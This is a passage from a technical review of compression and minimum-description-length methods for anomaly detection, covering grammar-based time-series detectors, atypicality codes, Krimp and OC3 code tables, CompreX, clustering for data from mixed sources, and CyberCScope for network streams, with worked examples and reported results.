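R0 describes the whole sequence, so it does not count. Of the other rules, two cover each abc, one covers each cba, and none covers xxx, which is therefore the suspected anomaly. (Sequitur itself would delete R2, which occurs only once, and write R1 as abc abc cba. One rule would then cover every word except xxx.)

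To apply this to a time series, Senin and colleagues slide a window along it one point at a time and turn each position into a SAX word. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical and often produce the same word, so they keep only the first word of each run, along with its position. For example,

```
aac aac abc abb acd aac aac aac abc
```

becomes aac abc abb acd aac abc. Sequitur then creates a rule for aac abc, which covers three words of the original sequence the first time and four the second time. In this way one rule can match a pattern even when it is stretched. Finally, they count how many rules cover each point of the series. They call the result the rule density curve, and its lowest stretches are the suspected anomalies. The time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the series, because the method never compares two stretches directly.

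In a heart recording, the curve dropped between points 462 and 484, where an expert had marked a very subtle premature beat. In a year of electricity use at a Dutch research centre, the curve showed the most unusual week, but the next most unusual were hard to pick out. Senin and colleagues therefore added a second method, RRA, which takes the stretches covered by rare rules or by none and measures how far each is from its nearest match elsewhere in the series. The three weeks RRA ranked highest all contained public holidays.

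HOTSAX, an established method, finds the stretch whose nearest match is most distant, but it needs the stretch's length in advance. On 14 series, RRA needed about 50% to 97% fewer distance calculations than HOTSAX. The two methods' top finds overlapped by 62% to 100%, and on one heart recording of more than 500,000 points they ranked the finds differently. This comparison mainly measures speed and agreement with HOTSAX, and does not give detection or false-alarm rates on labelled anomalies.

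The two grammar methods gave different results on a week of GPS data from a commuter who travelled by car and bicycle and once took a detour on purpose. Rule density fell to zero on a short stretch of the detour, but RRA missed it. RRA's top-ranked anomaly was a stretch with a poor GPS signal, and its third was a trip on which the commuter did not enter the usual car park.

The user still has to choose the window length, the number of segments per window and the number of letters. Senin and colleagues recommend basing the window on a natural cycle, such as a heartbeat or a week, though the anomalies found can be shorter or longer than the window. They tested the effect of these settings on a heart recording with one known anomaly, varying the window from 10 to 500 points, the segments from 3 to 20 and the letters from 3 to 12. Rule density found the anomaly with 1,460 combinations of settings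 and RRA with 7,100. The ranges contain about 88,000 whole-number combinations, so if they tried them all, rule density succeeded with fewer than 2% and RRA with about 8%. Many of the failures would come from settings that no sensible user would choose, but a user without a known anomaly has no direct way to check the choice.

The method also depends on the anomaly occurring only once. If the commuter had taken the same detour twice, Sequitur could have made a rule for it, and the density there would no longer be zero.

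### Is the method free of parameters?

Keogh and colleagues considered the objection that the compressor and its settings are parameters too. They replied that there is "no freedom in the choice", because one should use whatever compresses the data best. Experiments by Hurwitz and colleagues in 2026 test this reply, but only for classification, which assigns items to known classes, and not for anomaly detection. They used news articles, Android malware and images of handwritten digits. Their reference method used gzip with the NCD and gave each item the class of its nearest labelled example. With the same amount of training data, the best combination of settings raised accuracy over this reference by 0.013 on malware, 0.170 on news and 0.619 on digits.

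The compressor's effort setting had a small effect on accuracy. Raising zstandard from level 3 to level 15, which makes it search more thoroughly for matches, improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations. The average gain across all 110 was 0.016. The setting that compresses best is therefore a reasonable default.

How the files were joined mattered far more. Placing one image after the other gave an accuracy of 0.27 on the digits, while adding the two images pixel by pixel gave 0.85. Two handwritten sevens look alike but rarely contain the same strings of bytes, so a Lempel-Ziv compressor can copy little from one to the other. Adding the pixels makes similar shapes overlap before compression. Keogh's rule doesn't help with this choice because it concerns only the compressor. The same choice arises with several sensors, whose readings can be joined sensor by sensor or moment by moment.

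The third setting is how far back the compressor searches for repeated text. gzip usually searches only the last 32 kilobytes, and Hurwitz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the NCD rose towards 1 once the joined files no longer fitted within the search range. If each reading takes 16 characters, as in Keogh's printed heart data, 32 kilobytes hold about 2,000 readings, less than a tenth of the 21,600 in the heart recording. gzip then cannot use most of the series to compress a given window. This may do no harm for regular heartbeats, because the nearest 2,000 readings already contain many normal beats. But a weekly pattern recorded every minute has 10,080 readings in each cycle, so the previous week's matching readings would be out of range. SAX reduces the problem by shortening the text, but it adds settings of its own.

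In classification, good settings are fairly easy to find because labelled examples show which ones work. A user looking for unknown anomalies usually has no such examples. Keogh's method has far fewer settings than its rivals, and its results held over a sixteenfold range of window sizes. It is therefore fair to call it "parameter-light", a term its authors also use, but not "parameter-free".

### Better compression with worse accuracy

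If a compression distance is good because it approximates Kolmogorov complexity, a stronger compressor should give a better distance. Neural networks can now compress data much better than gzip. By September 2026, the best program on a public benchmark compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes, compared with 323 for gzip. Large language models can also serve as compressors when combined with arithmetic coding.

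In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) classified texts using language models as the compressors in the NCD. They found that compression rate alone did not predict accuracy. They put the result more bluntly in the title of a 2025 conference paper, "Large language models and normalized compression distance: Better compression yet worse accuracy". The models tested in this work include GPT-2 and Llama 3.

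In their 2026 survey, they suggest that the joined file is the likely cause. Two unrelated articles placed end to end differ from the text the model was trained on, so its predictions may be worse. The two kinds of compressor also save bytes in different ways. gzip starts with no information about English, so it can save bytes on a second article about football by reusing names and phrases from the first. A language model can already predict many of those phrases, so the first article helps only if it makes them more probable. The model may therefore compress each article very well and still save little by joining them.

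This result does not rule out all neural compressors, since the survey also describes an earlier study in which a neural image compressor gave higher accuracy than traditional ones when there were few labelled examples. The result also does not directly apply to detectors that score a log line by its perplexity under a language model, because they do not join files to compute a distance between them.

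### Does the distance work only because compressors are poor?

Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that compression distance finds anomalies only because real compressors approximate Kolmogorov complexity poorly, and they cite Keogh's 2004 paper as an example. Let x be a long record of normal data and y a sequence to test. Adapted to this case, the ideal distance is

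d = (K(x, y) − K(y)) / K(x),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. Suppose that normal data are tosses of a fair coin. If y is another series of tosses, it contains nothing that helps to describe x, so d is 1. If y is a string of zeros, it does not help either, and d is again 1. The ideal distance therefore cannot tell the anomaly from a normal sequence.

The argument is correct for coin tosses and for other data whose regularity is purely statistical. Take two strings of 1,000 bits in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.1. A typical one compresses to about 469 bits at best, and the two share only the frequency of ones, which takes about 5 bits to specify with enough precision. The ideal distance between them is therefore about 0.99, slightly less than the distance between unrelated strings. A Lempel-Ziv compressor has no such short encoding of the frequency.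 It collects strings from the source, which takes many bytes, and can reuse them to compress a second file from the same source. The objection is therefore right that the distance detects a shared source here because the compressor is inefficient.

The objection is weaker for data that repeat a shape. Suppose the shape of a normal heartbeat takes 2,000 bits to describe and the variation in each beat takes 300. Given the rest of the recording, the shortest description of a normal beat shrinks from about 2,300 bits to 300. The description of an irregular beat with its own shape shrinks much less, so even a perfect compressor would separate the two. The objection therefore does not explain away Keogh's results on sine waves, heartbeats and gun draws, which all repeat a shape, but it gets stronger as noise increases. If the readings have so many digits that the noise in each beat takes 20,000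 bits, the shared shape accounts for only about a tenth of the description, and the ideal distance is close to 1 for every beat. Turning the series into a few letters removes most of this noise.

Høst-Madsen and colleagues also object that an ordinary compressor keeps learning while it reads the item under test, which affects the added bytes as well as the distances. They trained one on a source that mostly repeats 101 and tested it on a source that mostly repeats 100. The compressor learned the new pattern so quickly that the change in code length was easy to miss, although the difference was obvious to the eye. For the same reason, a thousand copies of a new error message may add few more bytes to a compressed log than one copy does. Freezing the compressor after training avoids this. Suppose the normal source produces ones with probability 1/3 and the new source with probability 2/3. A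 compressor that adapts fully needs about 0.92 bits per symbol for either source, while one frozen on the normal source needs 1.25 for the new one.

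## Comparing two codes: atypical sequences

A compressor frozen on normal data detects a change from P(1) = 1/3 to P(1) = 2/3, but not a run of ones among fair coin tosses. Høst-Madsen and colleagues therefore compare two codes. The first is the best code for typical data, with its probabilities fixed in advance. The second is a universal code, which adapts to the sequence under test without using any information about typical data. They call a sequence atypical if the universal code describes it in fewer bits than the typical code. The number of bits saved is a computable stand-in for randomness deficiency, with the universal code replacing the shortest program.

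*A Pattern Dictionary Method for Anomaly Detection* (Sabeti, Oh and colleagues, 2022) uses two binary examples to show that neither code is enough alone. The table shows both examples for sequences of 900 symbols, calculated with a simple universal code that has 25 bits of overhead.

| Typical source | Sequence tested | Typical code (bits) | Universal code (bits) | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
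| Fair coin | 450 ones | 900 | 925 | −25 |
| Fair coin | 900 ones | 900 | 25 | 875 |
| P(1) = 1/3 | 300 ones | 826 | 851 | −25 |
| P(1) = 1/3 | 600 ones | 1,126 | 851 | 275 |

The typical code gives both fair-coin sequences the same length, so no threshold on that length can separate them. The last two sequences come from sources with the same entropy, so the universal code gives them the same length, and a detector that compares compression rates misses the change. In both cases, the difference between a sequence's lengths under the two codes identifies the anomaly.

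### Deriving the threshold

Without the overhead, a code fitted to a sequence's own frequencies would never be longer than the typical code, and almost every sequence would count as atypical. Høst-Madsen and colleagues therefore require that a decoder be able to recover the sequence from the bits alone, even though the detector never decodes.

Suppose that typical data are independent bits with P(1) = p, and that a sequence of l bits has a fraction p̂ of ones. The typical code needs

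l · [p̂ log₂(1/p) + (1 − p̂) log₂(1/(1 − p))] bits.

The universal code consists of four parts:

- a flag of τ bits, which tells the decoder to switch codes;
- the length of the sequence, about log₂ l bits;
- the frequency of ones, about ½ log₂ l bits;
- the sequence itself, l · H(p̂) bits, where H(p̂) is the entropy of a source with that frequency.

If about one sequence in a thousand is atypical, the flag should take about 10 bits. A complete code for the length needs several bits more than log₂ l, but this excess grows so slowly that τ can absorb it. Subtracting l · H(p̂) from the typical code length leaves l times the relative entropy D(p̂||p). The universal code is therefore shorter when

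D(p̂||p) > (τ + 1.5 log₂ l) / l.

For a fair coin with τ = 10, the alarm starts at 76 ones in 100 tosses or 593 in 1,000.

| Sequence | Typical code | Sequence at its own frequency | Flag, length and frequency | Universal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 ones in 100 | 100 | 81.1 | 20.0 | 101.1 |
| 76 ones in 100 | 100 | 79.5 | 20.0 | 99.5 |
| 592 ones in 1,000 | 1,000 | 975.4 | 24.9 | 1,000.4 |
| 593 ones in 1,000 | 1,000 | 974.9 | 24.9 | 999.8 |

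The same threshold limits false alarms. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result on sums of independent variables, typical data stray as far as p̂ in a given direction with probability at most 2^(−l·D(p̂||p)). At the threshold this equals 2^(−τ) · l^(−3/2). Allowing for both too many and too few ones gives

P(false alarm) ≤ 2^(1−τ) · l^(−3/2).

For 100 fair tosses and τ = 10, the bound is about two in a million, and the exact probability is about ten times lower. Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that, for long sequences, the probability declines as the length to the power −3/2.

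They prefer not to call these events false alarms, and argue that casino security would want to examine an extraordinary winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. This argument makes sense for someone exploring data, but an operator who has to respond to every alarm still needs to know how many will come from chance.

### Searching inside a long record

In a long record, an anomaly can start anywhere and have any length. Counting saved bits lets us compare a short stretch that differs greatly from the typical source with a long one that differs only slightly. With a fair coin and τ = 10, 17 ones in a row are enough for an alarm, as are 76 ones in 100 flips or 593 in 1,000.

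This search requires a threshold that depends on length. If the condition were simply l · D(p̂||p) > τ, then τ = 10 would correspond to an excess of about 3.7 standard deviations at every length. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the excess in an endless series of fair tosses eventually passes any fixed number of standard deviations. Every toss would then belong to some stretch that raises an alarm. With the term 1.5 log₂ l included, Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that the probability of this for a given fair toss is at most

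(K₁√τ + K₂) · 2^(−τ),

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Raising τ therefore makes chance alarms as rare as the user wishes.

(They also state that ½ log₂ l would be too small a term, so that leaving out the bits for the length would make everything atypical. The proof is faulty because it treats every visit of the running total to the threshold as a first crossing. Standard bounds on random walks show that any positive multiple of log₂ l is enough if τ is large.)

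The right τ still depends on the size of the record. A million fair tosses contain, on average, about four runs of 17 or more ones, so τ = 10 is too low for searching a record of that size.

### Learning the codes from data

A universal code that only counts ones cannot save any bits on 010101…, which has as many ones as zeros. Høst-Madsen and colleagues therefore use context-tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits before it and averages over models that look back different distances. They reject Lempel-Ziv compression because its excess length per symbol shrinks only in proportion to 1/log l, which is too slow for short anomalies. The richer code adds few false alarms. For fair-coin data, they prove that the false-alarm rate still falls as l^(−3/2) when the universal code may use any finite-state machine up to a fixed size. Each extra state adds parameters, and the code must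 save enough bits to offset the bits that describe them before an alarm can occur.

Their first experiments used 40,000 real coin tosses by two Berkeley students, with 20,217 heads. The excess of heads would save only 3.4 bits, below the threshold of 22.9 bits plus τ for a sequence of that length, so the record as a whole passes the frequency test. They then inserted other binary data into the tosses. An insertion from RANDU, a once popular random number generator with known defects, was the most atypical part of the record. Another insertion, which recorded whether each word in a history book was longer than the one before, also stood out.

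The word-length alarm does not show that the text itself has any structure, because comparing neighbours creates a pattern even in random numbers. Ignoring ties, three independent values in a row are in increasing order one time in six, while a fair coin gives two ones in a row one time in four. A third insertion, made in the same way from successive heart rates, produced a very strong signal that Høst-Madsen and colleagues could not explain.

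In the other experiments, they learned the typical code from normal data. After training on human DNA, the detector located fragments of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* or HIV DNA that they had inserted into different human sequences of about 20,000 bases. It also located the abnormal segment in a heart-rate recording after training on normal rhythms. These are individual demonstrations without detection or false-alarm rates.

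The search was also slow. It starts a new context tree at every position, so looking for anomalies of up to L symbols means maintaining L trees at once. The software could not handle anomalies longer than a few hundred symbols, so the researchers had to shorten each foreign DNA fragment, originally about 2,000 bases long, by cutting out its middle.

Sabeti and colleagues use a faster typical code based on a dictionary. They collect every string up to a maximum length from the training data, group the strings by length, and give the more frequent strings in each group shorter codewords. To encode a new sequence, the program repeatedly removes the longest dictionary string that matches the start of what remains. In their example, the training sequence is ABACADABBACCADDABABACADAB and the maximum length is three. The new sequence ABACAD splits into ABA and CAD and takes 9.2 bits, including the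 bits that give each string's length. DCBDCB contains no pair of adjacent letters found in the training sequence, so it splits into six single letters and takes 25.5 bits. The universal code is LZ78, which builds its dictionary from the new sequence alone.

The method was tested on data from the Mackey–Glass equation, which produces a chaotic time series. The training series had 3,000 points. Each of the 200 test series had 1,500 points, and the middle 500 were generated with different parameters. Every method scored windows of 100 points after the values were rounded to 10, 45 or 90 levels. The table gives the average AUROC.

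| Method | 10 levels | 45 levels | 90 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary code minus LZ78 code | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.963 |
| Dictionary code alone | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.959 |
| Number of phrases copied from training data (Ziv–Merhav) | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Compression-based dissimilarity (CDM) | 0.787 | 0.940 | 0.957 |
| Distance to nearest training window | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Frequency of short strings (t-STIDE) | 0.725 | 0.881 | 0.897 |

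Comparing two codes gave the best result at every resolution, but its advantage over the dictionary alone was at most 0.018. At 90 levels, the first four methods were within one standard deviation of each other. These results are weak evidence that the second code helps, though the test did not include the kind of anomaly for which it is most useful, a simple pattern among otherwise random data. On a laptop, building the dictionary took only 15 seconds at the highest resolution, and scoring a test series took another 15.

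Sabeti and colleagues also applied the detector to two volunteers who had been exposed to a cold virus. A wristband recorded their heart rate and skin temperature for three days before exposure, which served as training data, and for five days afterwards. In one volunteer, all the anomalies it found occurred while the person was shedding virus. The other had a mild infection with little shedding, and the detector found no anomalies. Two people are too few to estimate how often the detector would miss an infection or raise an alarm in someone healthy.

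Subtracting one code length from the other also discards information. If both are unusually short by the same amount, the difference looks normal. *Universal Anomaly Detection and Applications* (Oh, 2023) keeps the two lengths as separate coordinates, measures them for several window lengths, and looks for points far from those of normal data. On the same Mackey–Glass anomaly, this method raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.985 at 10 levels and from 0.955 to 0.981 at 45. Much of the gain seems to come from the extra window lengths. At 45 levels, accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93 with one window length and 0.97 with several.

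### From symbols to measurements

Rounding a measurement to a few levels can hide an anomaly, but an exact real number has infinitely many digits and therefore no finite code length. In a companion paper on signals, Høst-Madsen and colleagues round to r binary places, where r is large. A value x with probability density f(x) then takes about −log₂ f(x) + r bits under either code, and r cancels in the comparison. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a possible shift in its mean, the condition for an alarm is

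l · x̄² / (2σ² ln 2) > τ + 1.5 log₂ l,

where x̄ is the average of l readings. With τ = 10 and 100 readings, the average has to be 5.3 standard errors from zero. The right-hand side is the same as for binary data because the alternative again has one unknown parameter.

No universal code for real numbers covers as many patterns as context-tree weighting does for bits, so the analyst has to choose which properties to measure. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, build a code from each choice. They compute a statistic from a batch of items and base the code on the highest-entropy distribution that matches the observed value. For the mean and variance, this is the normal distribution. The code has the same average length for every source with that value of the statistic, and no other code has a shorter worst-case average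 length over those sources.

They combine many such codes in a weighted sum. If Pᵢ is the distribution for statistic i, and Lᵢ is the number of bits needed to identify the statistic and state its value, a batch x raises an alarm when

−log₂ Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) Pᵢ(x) + τ < −log₂ P(x).

The weights are important because detailed statistics take many bits to describe. Describing all the variances and correlations of 64 measurements takes 2,080 numbers. For a batch of 200 items, each number needs about ½ log₂ 200 = 3.8 bits, so the full set needs almost 8,000 bits. The 64 variances alone need only about 245 bits. A small change in the variances could therefore be detected with the simpler code but missed with the detailed one. The weighted sum includes both kinds of code, along with intermediate ones that describe only some of the correlations.

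The approach can also detect exact repeats. Suppose typical values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each statistic is a histogram with a different number of bins. Two identical values share a bin however narrow the bins are, and the saving grows with the number of bins. Abolfazli and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the number of bins, the weighted test flags any batch containing a repeated value. Real sensors round their readings, so some repeats are normal and the typical model has to allow for them.

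The universal code also starts with no knowledge of P, so if normal data are complicated, it may need a great many items to learn their ordinary structure before it can save bits on a small deviation. Abolfazli and colleagues therefore train Glow, an invertible neural network, to transform normal data into approximately normally distributed values. They compare the two codes on the transformed data, where a simple statistic may be enough to reveal the deviation.

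They tested this on batches of handwritten digits, shrunk from 28 × 28 to 8 × 8 pixels because the method has to invert large matrices. The comparison method, Typicality, uses a batch's average code length under the model of normal digits and does not fit an alternative model. The table shows the AUROC for three of the alterations.

| Alteration | Two codes, batch of 50 | Typicality, batch of 50 | Two codes, batch of 200 | Typicality, batch of 200 |
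|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom between 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.000 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
| Reduced brightness | 0.883 | 0.430 | 0.949 | 0.315 |
| Zoom between 1 and 1.1 | 0.788 | 0.944 | 0.911 | 0.980 |

The slight zoom in the last row was the only one of eleven tests in which Typicality did better. On the first two alterations it performed at or below chance, which is strong evidence that the second code can matter. However, the method judges whole batches, so an alarm does not identify the unusual images. One strange digit among 50 normal ones may also not save enough bits to trigger an alarm.

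### When one of the codes is poor

An inaccurate typical code makes ordinary data look atypical. Suppose we believe a coin is fair, but it lands heads 55% of the time. The universal code then saves 0.0072 bits per toss, and with τ = 10 an ordinary record of about 3,900 tosses raises an alarm. Longer records make the problem worse, because the savings grow faster than the threshold. Even background noise may therefore need a careful model. Høst-Madsen and colleagues searched hydrophone recordings from Hawaii for whale calls. The typical signal was a mixture of waves, wind and rain, which they modelled by predicting each sample from the ten before it.

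Learning the typical code from examples requires enough data to cover normal behaviour. After a context it has never seen, the frozen context tree can only combine its estimates for shorter contexts with a default probability of 1/2, so a rare but harmless event can have a long code. More training data reduce this problem but enlarge the tree. A full binary tree that looks back 20 bits has about two million nodes.

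A poor universal code has the opposite effect and misses anomalies whose structure it cannot express. Context-tree weighting detected the defects of RANDU, but it would find nothing in the output of a secure generator. A dictionary of repeated strings has similar limits. When Oh applied the dictionary code to image features extracted by a neural network, the AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for handwritten digits but only from 0.53 to 0.74 for small colour photographs.

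Adding more universal codes widens the range of detectable anomalies, and, as with averaged e-values, the penalty is only a few bits. But the detector must run every code on every stretch it tests, so computing time is likely to limit the search long before the penalty does.

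## Pattern dictionaries for tables of records

Compressors for sequences look for strings that repeat in order. The columns of a table of records have no meaningful order, so its repeating patterns are combinations of values, such as guest accounts that connect over Wi-Fi at night. MDL applies directly to these combinations. The analyst chooses a class of dictionaries and a formula for their length, then looks for the dictionary that gives the shortest two-part code. Neither the formula nor the search involves programs or universal machines, and anyone can calculate the length of a given description by counting.

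### How Krimp builds a code table

The best-known method of this kind is Krimp (Dutch for "to shrink"), which Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes describe in *KRIMP* (2010). It treats each record as a set of items. In a shopping basket the items are products, and in a table with fixed columns they are values such as "account = guest". The dictionary, called a code table, lists sets of items (itemsets) and gives each a codeword. It always includes every item on its own, so it can describe any record.

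To encode a record, Krimp goes through the code table from the largest itemsets to the smallest, taking the more frequent first when sizes are equal. It uses the first itemset that fits entirely inside the record, removes those items, and repeats this until nothing is left. The itemsets it used are the record's cover. The usage of an itemset X is the number of records with X in their cover, and its code length is

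L(X) = −log₂ (usage of X / total usage of all itemsets).

Encoding the code table also takes bits. Each row consists of an itemset, written with the codes its items would have in a table of single items, and the itemset's own codeword. Rows that are never used to encode the data add no bits.

Krimp starts with a table of single items. The candidates are all itemsets that occur in at least a chosen number of records, known as the minimum support. Krimp tries the most frequent candidates first and keeps one only if the total length of the table and data falls. Each time it keeps a candidate, it also checks whether removing any row that is now used less would shorten the total further.

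Here are ten login records:

| Copies | Account | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | staff | wired | day |
| 4 | guest | Wi-Fi | night |
| 1 | guest | wired | night |

With a minimum support of two, Krimp accepts three patterns:

| Code table | Data (bits) | Table (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items only | 77.3 | 31.1 | 108.4 |
| + {staff, wired, day} | 43.6 | 30.5 | 74.1 |
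| + {guest, night} | 27.4 | 26.9 | 54.3 |
| + {guest, Wi-Fi, night} | 18.4 | 32.6 | 51.0 |

The last pattern makes the table 5.7 bits longer but the data 8.9 bits shorter. Only one record still uses {guest, night} after that, but removing this row would raise the total to 60.1 bits, so it stays. The code lengths of the individual records now identify the outlier:

| Record | Single items only (bits) | Final code table (bits) |
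|---|---|---|
| staff, wired, day | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| guest, Wi-Fi, night | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| guest, wired, night | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Each value in the odd record is common, so the record looks as normal as the staff logins under a code for single values, and more normal than the other guest logins. With the patterns, {guest, night} and {wired} cover the record at 3.46 bits each, and it takes more than four times as many bits as any other record.

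### From code table to detector

*The Odd One Out* (Smets and Vreeken, 2011) turned Krimp into an anomaly detector called OC3. OC3 builds a code table from records that are all or mostly normal, encodes each new record with it, and flags the record if its code is longer than a threshold. Items with zero usage would have infinitely long codes, so *An MDL-Based Classifier for Transactional Datasets with Application in Malware Detection* (Asadi and Varadharajan, 2019) gives them a small usage instead. Unlike randomness deficiency, OC3 misses unusually simple records because it flags only long codes. For example, Krimp encodes only the items that are present, so an empty shopping basket takes no bits and is never flagged.

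The threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The probability that a code length exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). To limit false alarms to 10%, the user sets k to 3. To limit them to 1%, the user sets k to 9.95. If normal records average 30 bits with a standard deviation of 5, the thresholds are 45 and 80 bits. The bound is loose for most distributions, so the 80-bit threshold may miss many anomalies.

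A few known outliers can help in choosing a better threshold. OC3 makes thousands of artificial outliers by swapping items in the known ones, favoring swaps that give short codes, and uses them to estimate how long the codes of future outliers will be. In a test on handwritten digits, the 10% threshold for one digit gave 5% false alarms and missed 0.2% of the outliers. Adjusting the threshold using four known outliers changed these rates to 1.8% and 1.5%.

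Smets and Vreeken compared OC3 with two other detectors on 13 data sets, treating each class in turn as normal and the others as outliers. OC3 had an average AUROC of 0.846, almost the same as the 0.847 of support vector data description, which draws a boundary around the normal data. A nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.801. OC3 did well on large data sets. On 67,557 positions from the game Connect-4, it scored 0.737, compared with 0.551 for the support vector method. On a diabetes data set with 768 records, it scored 0.509, barely better than guessing, while the support vector method scored 0.653. A data set this small provides too little evidence to justify many patterns under MDL, but this one also contains many identical records with different class labels, which no detector can separate.

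The main advantage over these rivals is that a user can see why a record has a long code. Smets and Vreeken demonstrated this on newborns' blood tests for MCADD, a rare metabolic disorder that kills 20 to 25% of undiagnosed patients. The data covered 32,916 healthy babies and 8 with the disorder, and all 8 were among the 15 records with the longest codes. The covers of these 8 records grouped the same substances and ratios that specialists use for diagnosis. The ranking is impressive, but eight cases are too few to estimate how many a screening programme would miss.

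OC3 can also search for small changes that would make a record normal. When the researchers altered one value in a healthy baby's record, OC3 found that value and restored it, while no single change shortened the code of a true outlier by much. A small change that greatly shortens a record's code suggests an error but cannot prove one. In the login example, changing "wired" to "Wi-Fi" shortens the odd record from 6.9 bits to 1.5. The connection type may have been recorded wrongly, or a guest may have plugged a laptop into the office network.

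### A code table for each group of columns

Krimp's single code table wastes bits when some columns are unrelated to others. Suppose a table has two unrelated groups of columns, each with ten equally common combinations of values. If Krimp has a pattern for each combination, every record uses two of 20 equally common patterns, which takes 2 · log₂ 20 = 8.6 bits. With a separate code table for each group, each code only has to distinguish ten patterns, so the record takes 2 · log₂ 10 = 6.6 bits.

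*Fast and reliable anomaly detection in categorical data* (Akoglu, Tong and colleagues, 2012) introduced CompreX, which uses this saving. CompreX starts with a code table for each column and repeatedly merges the groups of columns that save the most when combined. A record's score is the sum of its code lengths in all the tables. Because CompreX builds patterns as it merges groups, it needs no list of candidate patterns and no minimum support. Akoglu (2012) reports in *Mining and Modeling Real-world Networks* that its running time grows linearly with the number of records and columns, and describes CompreX as much more efficient than Krimp.

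In *Categorical anomaly detection in heterogeneous data using minimum description length clustering*, Cheney and Berrada (2020) later ran both programs on 14 data sets and found the opposite, with CompreX generally slower. They suggest that Krimp's software had matured in the meantime. They also ran Krimp in C++ and CompreX in Matlab, which is usually slower, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast the algorithms are. CompreX was more accurate, as measured by AUROC, on seven data sets and Krimp on four, and they tied on three.

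### Records from mixed sources

Cheney and Berrada were mainly concerned with data from several sources. On a computer, system processes and user processes behave differently, and a code fitted to both describes an average that may match neither. Suppose each record marks which of 20 actions a process has performed, with one column per action. Half the processes perform each action with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Across all processes, each action has probability 0.5, so a code that treats the columns separately uses 20 bits for every record. A process that performs exactly ten of the actions is very unusual for either group, but this code gives it the same score as every other process.

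If each group has its own code and one added bit states the group, a typical record with 18 actions takes 10.4 bits, while the record with ten actions takes 35.7. To find the groups, Cheney and Berrada adapt k-means, a standard clustering method. They first assign the records to k clusters at random. They then fit a code to each cluster and move every record to the cluster whose code describes it in the fewest bits, repeating these two steps until the total length stops falling. They do this for several values of k and keep the value that gives the shortest total description, including the bits for the codes.

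One synthetic test used a mix of records from three sources, plus three anomalies drawn from the average of the three distributions. With a single code for separate columns, the anomalies ranked 35th, 1,315th and 1,655th. With clustering, the description was more than 30% shorter and the anomalies ranked 17th, 42nd and 109th.

The realistic tests used eight data sets from a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, in which simulated attackers broke into computers running Windows, BSD, Linux and Android. Each record lists the kinds of action one process performed. The data sets have between 102 and 282,087 records, and in most of them attacks make up 0.1% or less. The table gives averages over these eight data sets and over six general ones. The last column shows nDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to anomalies near the top of the ranking.

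| Method | AUROC, general data | AUROC, attacks | nDCG, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns | 0.708 | 0.866 | 0.411 |
| Separate columns, clustered | 0.713 | 0.910 | 0.484 |
| Krimp | 0.636 | 0.895 | 0.378 |
| CompreX | 0.715 | 0.894 | 0.493 |

Clustering made the simplest code competitive with the pattern-based ones on the attack data. It helped Krimp and CompreX much less, and Krimp often compressed best with a single cluster. Cheney and Berrada suggest that code tables are already flexible enough to represent several kinds of process, since each kind can have its own patterns. So failure on mixed sources is mainly a weakness of simple codes. The clustered versions also took several times as long to run, up to ten times for CompreX.

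Clustering can also hide anomalies. On Probe, a data set of 64,759 records, it lowered the AUROC of the simple code from 0.951 to 0.937, even though it shortened the description. According to the paper, the anomalies may lie close to one large cluster but far from the data as a whole. Another possibility is that they formed clusters of their own, since about 4,100 of the records (6.4%) were anomalies.

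Even the better scores leave a lot of work for a security analyst. On one Linux data set of 247,160 processes, the clustered method had an AUROC of 0.887, which means that on average about 28,000 normal processes ranked above each attack process.

### Updating the description of a stream

A table of network events keeps growing, and its normal patterns change. *CYBERCSCOPE* (Nakamura, Kawabata and colleagues, 2025) maintains a compressed summary of the stream and scores each new block of events. The summary divides the past into stretches and assigns each one to a regime, which is a probability model of the traffic. Each regime mixes 48 components, which use frequencies to describe destination ports and gamma distributions to describe quantities such as connection times. Gamma distributions allow for many short connections and a few very long ones without rounding the times into categories.

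For each new block, CyberCScope compares the number of bits needed to stay in the current regime, return to an earlier one or create a new one. Suppose the block takes 9,000 bits under the current regime and 8,500 under an earlier one, including the bits to record the switch. A new regime takes 3,000 bits to describe but encodes the block in 5,000, for a total of 8,000. This is the lowest total, so CyberCScope adds the new regime to its summary. The anomaly score, however, is the block's code length under the regime that has covered the most time so far. An attack that lasts for many blocks can therefore have its own regime and still keep a high score, whereas a compressor that keeps learning would soon treat it as normal.

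The researchers tested the method on corrected versions of two public intrusion data sets with up to 18 million events, using four-minute blocks in one and 30-second blocks in the other. The method had a higher AUROC and a larger area under the precision-recall curve than MemStream, which uses a neural network with a memory, and CubeScope, an earlier method, by some of the same researchers, that rounds quantities into categories. The paper plots these scores but doesn't state them in the text. Separate regimes matched several attacks, including password guessing and Slowloris, which ties up a server by sending requests at long intervals. Computing time grew linearly with the number of events. Most four-minute blocks took less than four minutes to process, so the program could usually keep up with the stream.

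Using the most common regime as the standard partly brings back the problem of mixed sources. If a company's traffic follows one regime by day and another during nightly backups, the backups will score high every night. Cheney and Berrada's score avoids this because it uses whichever cluster describes the record best. But if attacks are common enough to form a cluster, their scores will fall too.

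### Choices made by hand

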